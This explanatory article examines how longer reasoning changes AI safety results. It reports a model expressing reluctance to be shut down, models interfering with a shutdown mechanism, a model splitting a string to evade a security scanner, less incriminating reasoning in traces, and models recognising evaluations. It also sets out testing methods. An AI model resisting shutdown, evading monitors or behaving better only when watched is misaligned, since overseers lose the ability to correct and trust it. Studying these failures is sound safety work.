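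Hiding the trace from users removes that risk, and the developer can still read it to look for misconduct. But a longer trace does not necessarily give the developer more information. OpenAI says in the system card (safety report) it published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that Astra is less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

Finally, better reasoning can make a successful attack more harmful. OpenAI warned in its o1 system card that reasoning could increase the risks that come with greater intelligence. If an attack succeeds half as often but each success does more than twice as much harm, the expected harm increases.

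### Willingness to be turned off

Gema and colleagues also used 15 sets of questions about risks from advanced AI. One set, called Survival Instinct, tests whether the model objects to being turned off. In a typical question, the developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the model. The model has to choose between "I am okay with that" and "I am not okay with that".

The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning budget grew. The share rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3 and stayed at 71% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to reply that it had no emotions or preferences about its continued operation. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, it expressed a preference for continuing but discussed it mainly in terms of usefulness. With 16,384 tokens, it wrote of "a deep reluctance" to lose the ability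 to interact and help, though it often expressed uncertainty about whether this feeling was real or simulated.

Most of the other results were flat or noisy. A few models gave less desirable answers about accepting changes to their training once reasoning was switched on, but their answers mostly got no worse with longer reasoning. Gema and colleagues discussed Survival Instinct because its trends were clear, but with 15 sets of questions and several models, a few trends may appear by chance. The Sonnet 4 result shows that stated preferences can change with the reasoning budget, but not that they generally do.

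The drop from 60% to 47% may reflect less consistent answers rather than a growing preference for survival. With two options, a model that answers at random accepts being turned off half the time, so a model that starts at 60% and becomes less consistent will move toward 50%. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) found that Sonnet 4 gave a different response to a question about being disconnected in nearly every sample. Repeating each question many times at each budget would help separate the two explanations, because growing randomness would make answers to the same question vary more, while a growing preference for survival would lead the model to object consistently on more questions.

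### Statements and conduct

A model's predictions about its own behavior are usually a poor guide to what it will do. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict their behavior in nine kinds of test, such as how often they would abandon a right answer when a user objected. The correlation between predicted and measured rates averaged only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" did at least as well, at 0.28. For harmful behaviors, the models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

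*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. For several traits, the more strongly a model agreed that it had the trait, the less its choices in realistic situations tended to reflect it.

However, a model's description of itself can affect its choices, at least in test scenarios and after training. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), researchers trained five models on different descriptions of what they are, without including any preferences or actions. Models trained to identify with their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, became 45 percentage points more likely to reject an operation that would end those weights. Results moved in the predicted direction in 72 of 75 comparisons. Writing about reluctance in a trace does not retrain the model, but the words stay in its context and could influence what it does next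 in the same run.

Researchers have to let a model act to learn how it behaves. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which some models with tool access interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. Such a model might still say that it is willing to be turned off, because it interferes to finish the task rather than to survive. Running such experiments at several reasoning budgets would be much more informative about safety than repeating the multiple-choice questions.

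It is also unclear which of Sonnet 4's answers was more truthful, because this question has no known correct answer, as counting fruit does. Gema and colleagues suggest that the short answers may be simplified denials and the long ones more nuanced reflection. Models tend to flatter themselves, which gives this some support, since a quick denial sounds safest. But the researchers had told the model to use its whole budget, and a model that has to write thousands of tokens about how it feels may make up feelings to write about.

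Limiting the reasoning budget could help if longer reasoning creates Sonnet 4's preference for survival. But if the model has that preference at every budget and longer reasoning only reveals it, a limit would hide the problem without solving it.

### Consistent and random failures

Two models can fail equally often and still pose very different risks. For example, one might have a 10% chance of failing on each attempt at any task, while the other always fails on the same tenth of the tasks and never on the rest.

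Hägele and colleagues separate these cases by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. If a pass counts as 1, a failure as 0, and the model passes a task with probability p, then

bias² = (1 − p)² and variance = p(1 − p)

Bias² and variance add up to 1 − p, the failure rate. For the model that fails at random, p is 0.9, so bias² is 0.01 and variance is 0.09, and 90% of its error comes from variance. For the consistent model, p is always 0 or 1, so none of its error comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence".

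| | Random failures | Consistent failures |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt fails | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of five attempts fails | 0.9% | 10% |
| At least one of 20 attempts fails | 88% | 10% |

A majority vote nearly eliminates the random failures but doesn't reduce the consistent ones. However, someone who makes the same harmful request 20 times will probably get at least one harmful answer from the random model, while the consistent model still refuses nine in ten harmful requests, however often each is repeated. Random failures are also dangerous when a single action does lasting harm, because there may be no chance to take a vote before a model deletes a file or sends an email.

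Consistent failures are easier to reproduce, but a tester first has to think of a case that triggers them. They can also do more damage at scale. If thousands of copies of a model make the same mistake, the effects may add up instead of canceling out, and a copy assigned to check the others may approve the mistake. The most serious consistent failure is a model competently pursuing a goal its developers did not intend.

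Hägele and colleagues measured incoherence in Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 samples per question. On science questions and programming tasks, they split each model's attempts at the same problem into a shorter half and a longer half. Failures in the longer half were substantially more random, even though the two halves were about equally accurate.

When the researchers raised the reasoning budget on the science questions, however, accuracy improved, and the random share of the error fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Allowing more reasoning therefore does not necessarily make failures more random. A model may reason for longer when it is unsure, which would also make its answers vary. An unusually long trace is a reason to check the answer, but weak evidence that a shorter trace would have been better.

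Hägele and colleagues expect failures on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their evidence comes mostly from tasks with known right answers, where the training objective was probably close to what the developers wanted. They acknowledge that consistent errors could dominate when training rewards the wrong thing. The random share of error doesn't measure how much harm a failure does.

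Long runs can also produce deliberate misconduct. In a 2026 account of its safeguards for long-running models, OpenAI describes a model that evaded a security scanner by splitting up a string so that it never appeared whole. The model's reasoning explicitly gave evasion as the purpose. OpenAI notes that each step in such a run can look acceptable while the sequence as a whole does not. The company paused internal use of the model and rebuilt the safety system.

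### Testing every budget that people will use

Developers sometimes assume that safety results carry over from one amount of compute to another. GPT-5 has a "pro" version that runs the reasoning model with additional parallel compute. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI treated the ordinary reasoning model's safety results as strong proxies for the pro version's and did not rerun those tests on the pro version.

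More inference compute may make a model safer, but if the system samples several answers in parallel, the effect depends on how it combines them. Suppose a model refuses a certain harmful request 95% of the time. If the system samples eight independent answers and picks any detailed answer over a refusal, the chance of a harmful response rises from 5% to 34%. A majority vote would reduce it to almost zero.

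Results for one model may not apply to another. On factual questions, several models gave more wrong answers at higher effort, while Grok-3 mini gave fewer. Developers therefore need to test each model separately at every setting they will offer, including the longest runs they will allow. Models do not always use their full token budget, so testers should also record how many tokens each run used.

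Testers need to include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score if they only counted refusals of harmful requests. They also need to try each request several times to distinguish random failures from consistent ones. If a model can use tools, they need to observe what it does as well as what it says.

A model may also do well at high effort because it has recognized the test. According to Forkast, a news site, the testing organization Apollo Research found that in 41.1% of samples at high effort, GPT-6 Astra showed signs of knowing it was being evaluated. A figure for one setting can't show whether awareness increases with effort. If it does, a model could appear safer at high effort only because it behaves better when it knows it is being tested. Comparing runs with and without signs of awareness at each effort setting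 would help to check this.

Testing for rare failures takes many runs. If a model completes 300 independent runs without a failure, a tester can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1% on tasks like those. This result applies only to the effort setting tested, so testing five settings would take 1,500 runs, and runs at the highest settings use the most compute. A developer who cannot test every setting can offer only those it has tested.
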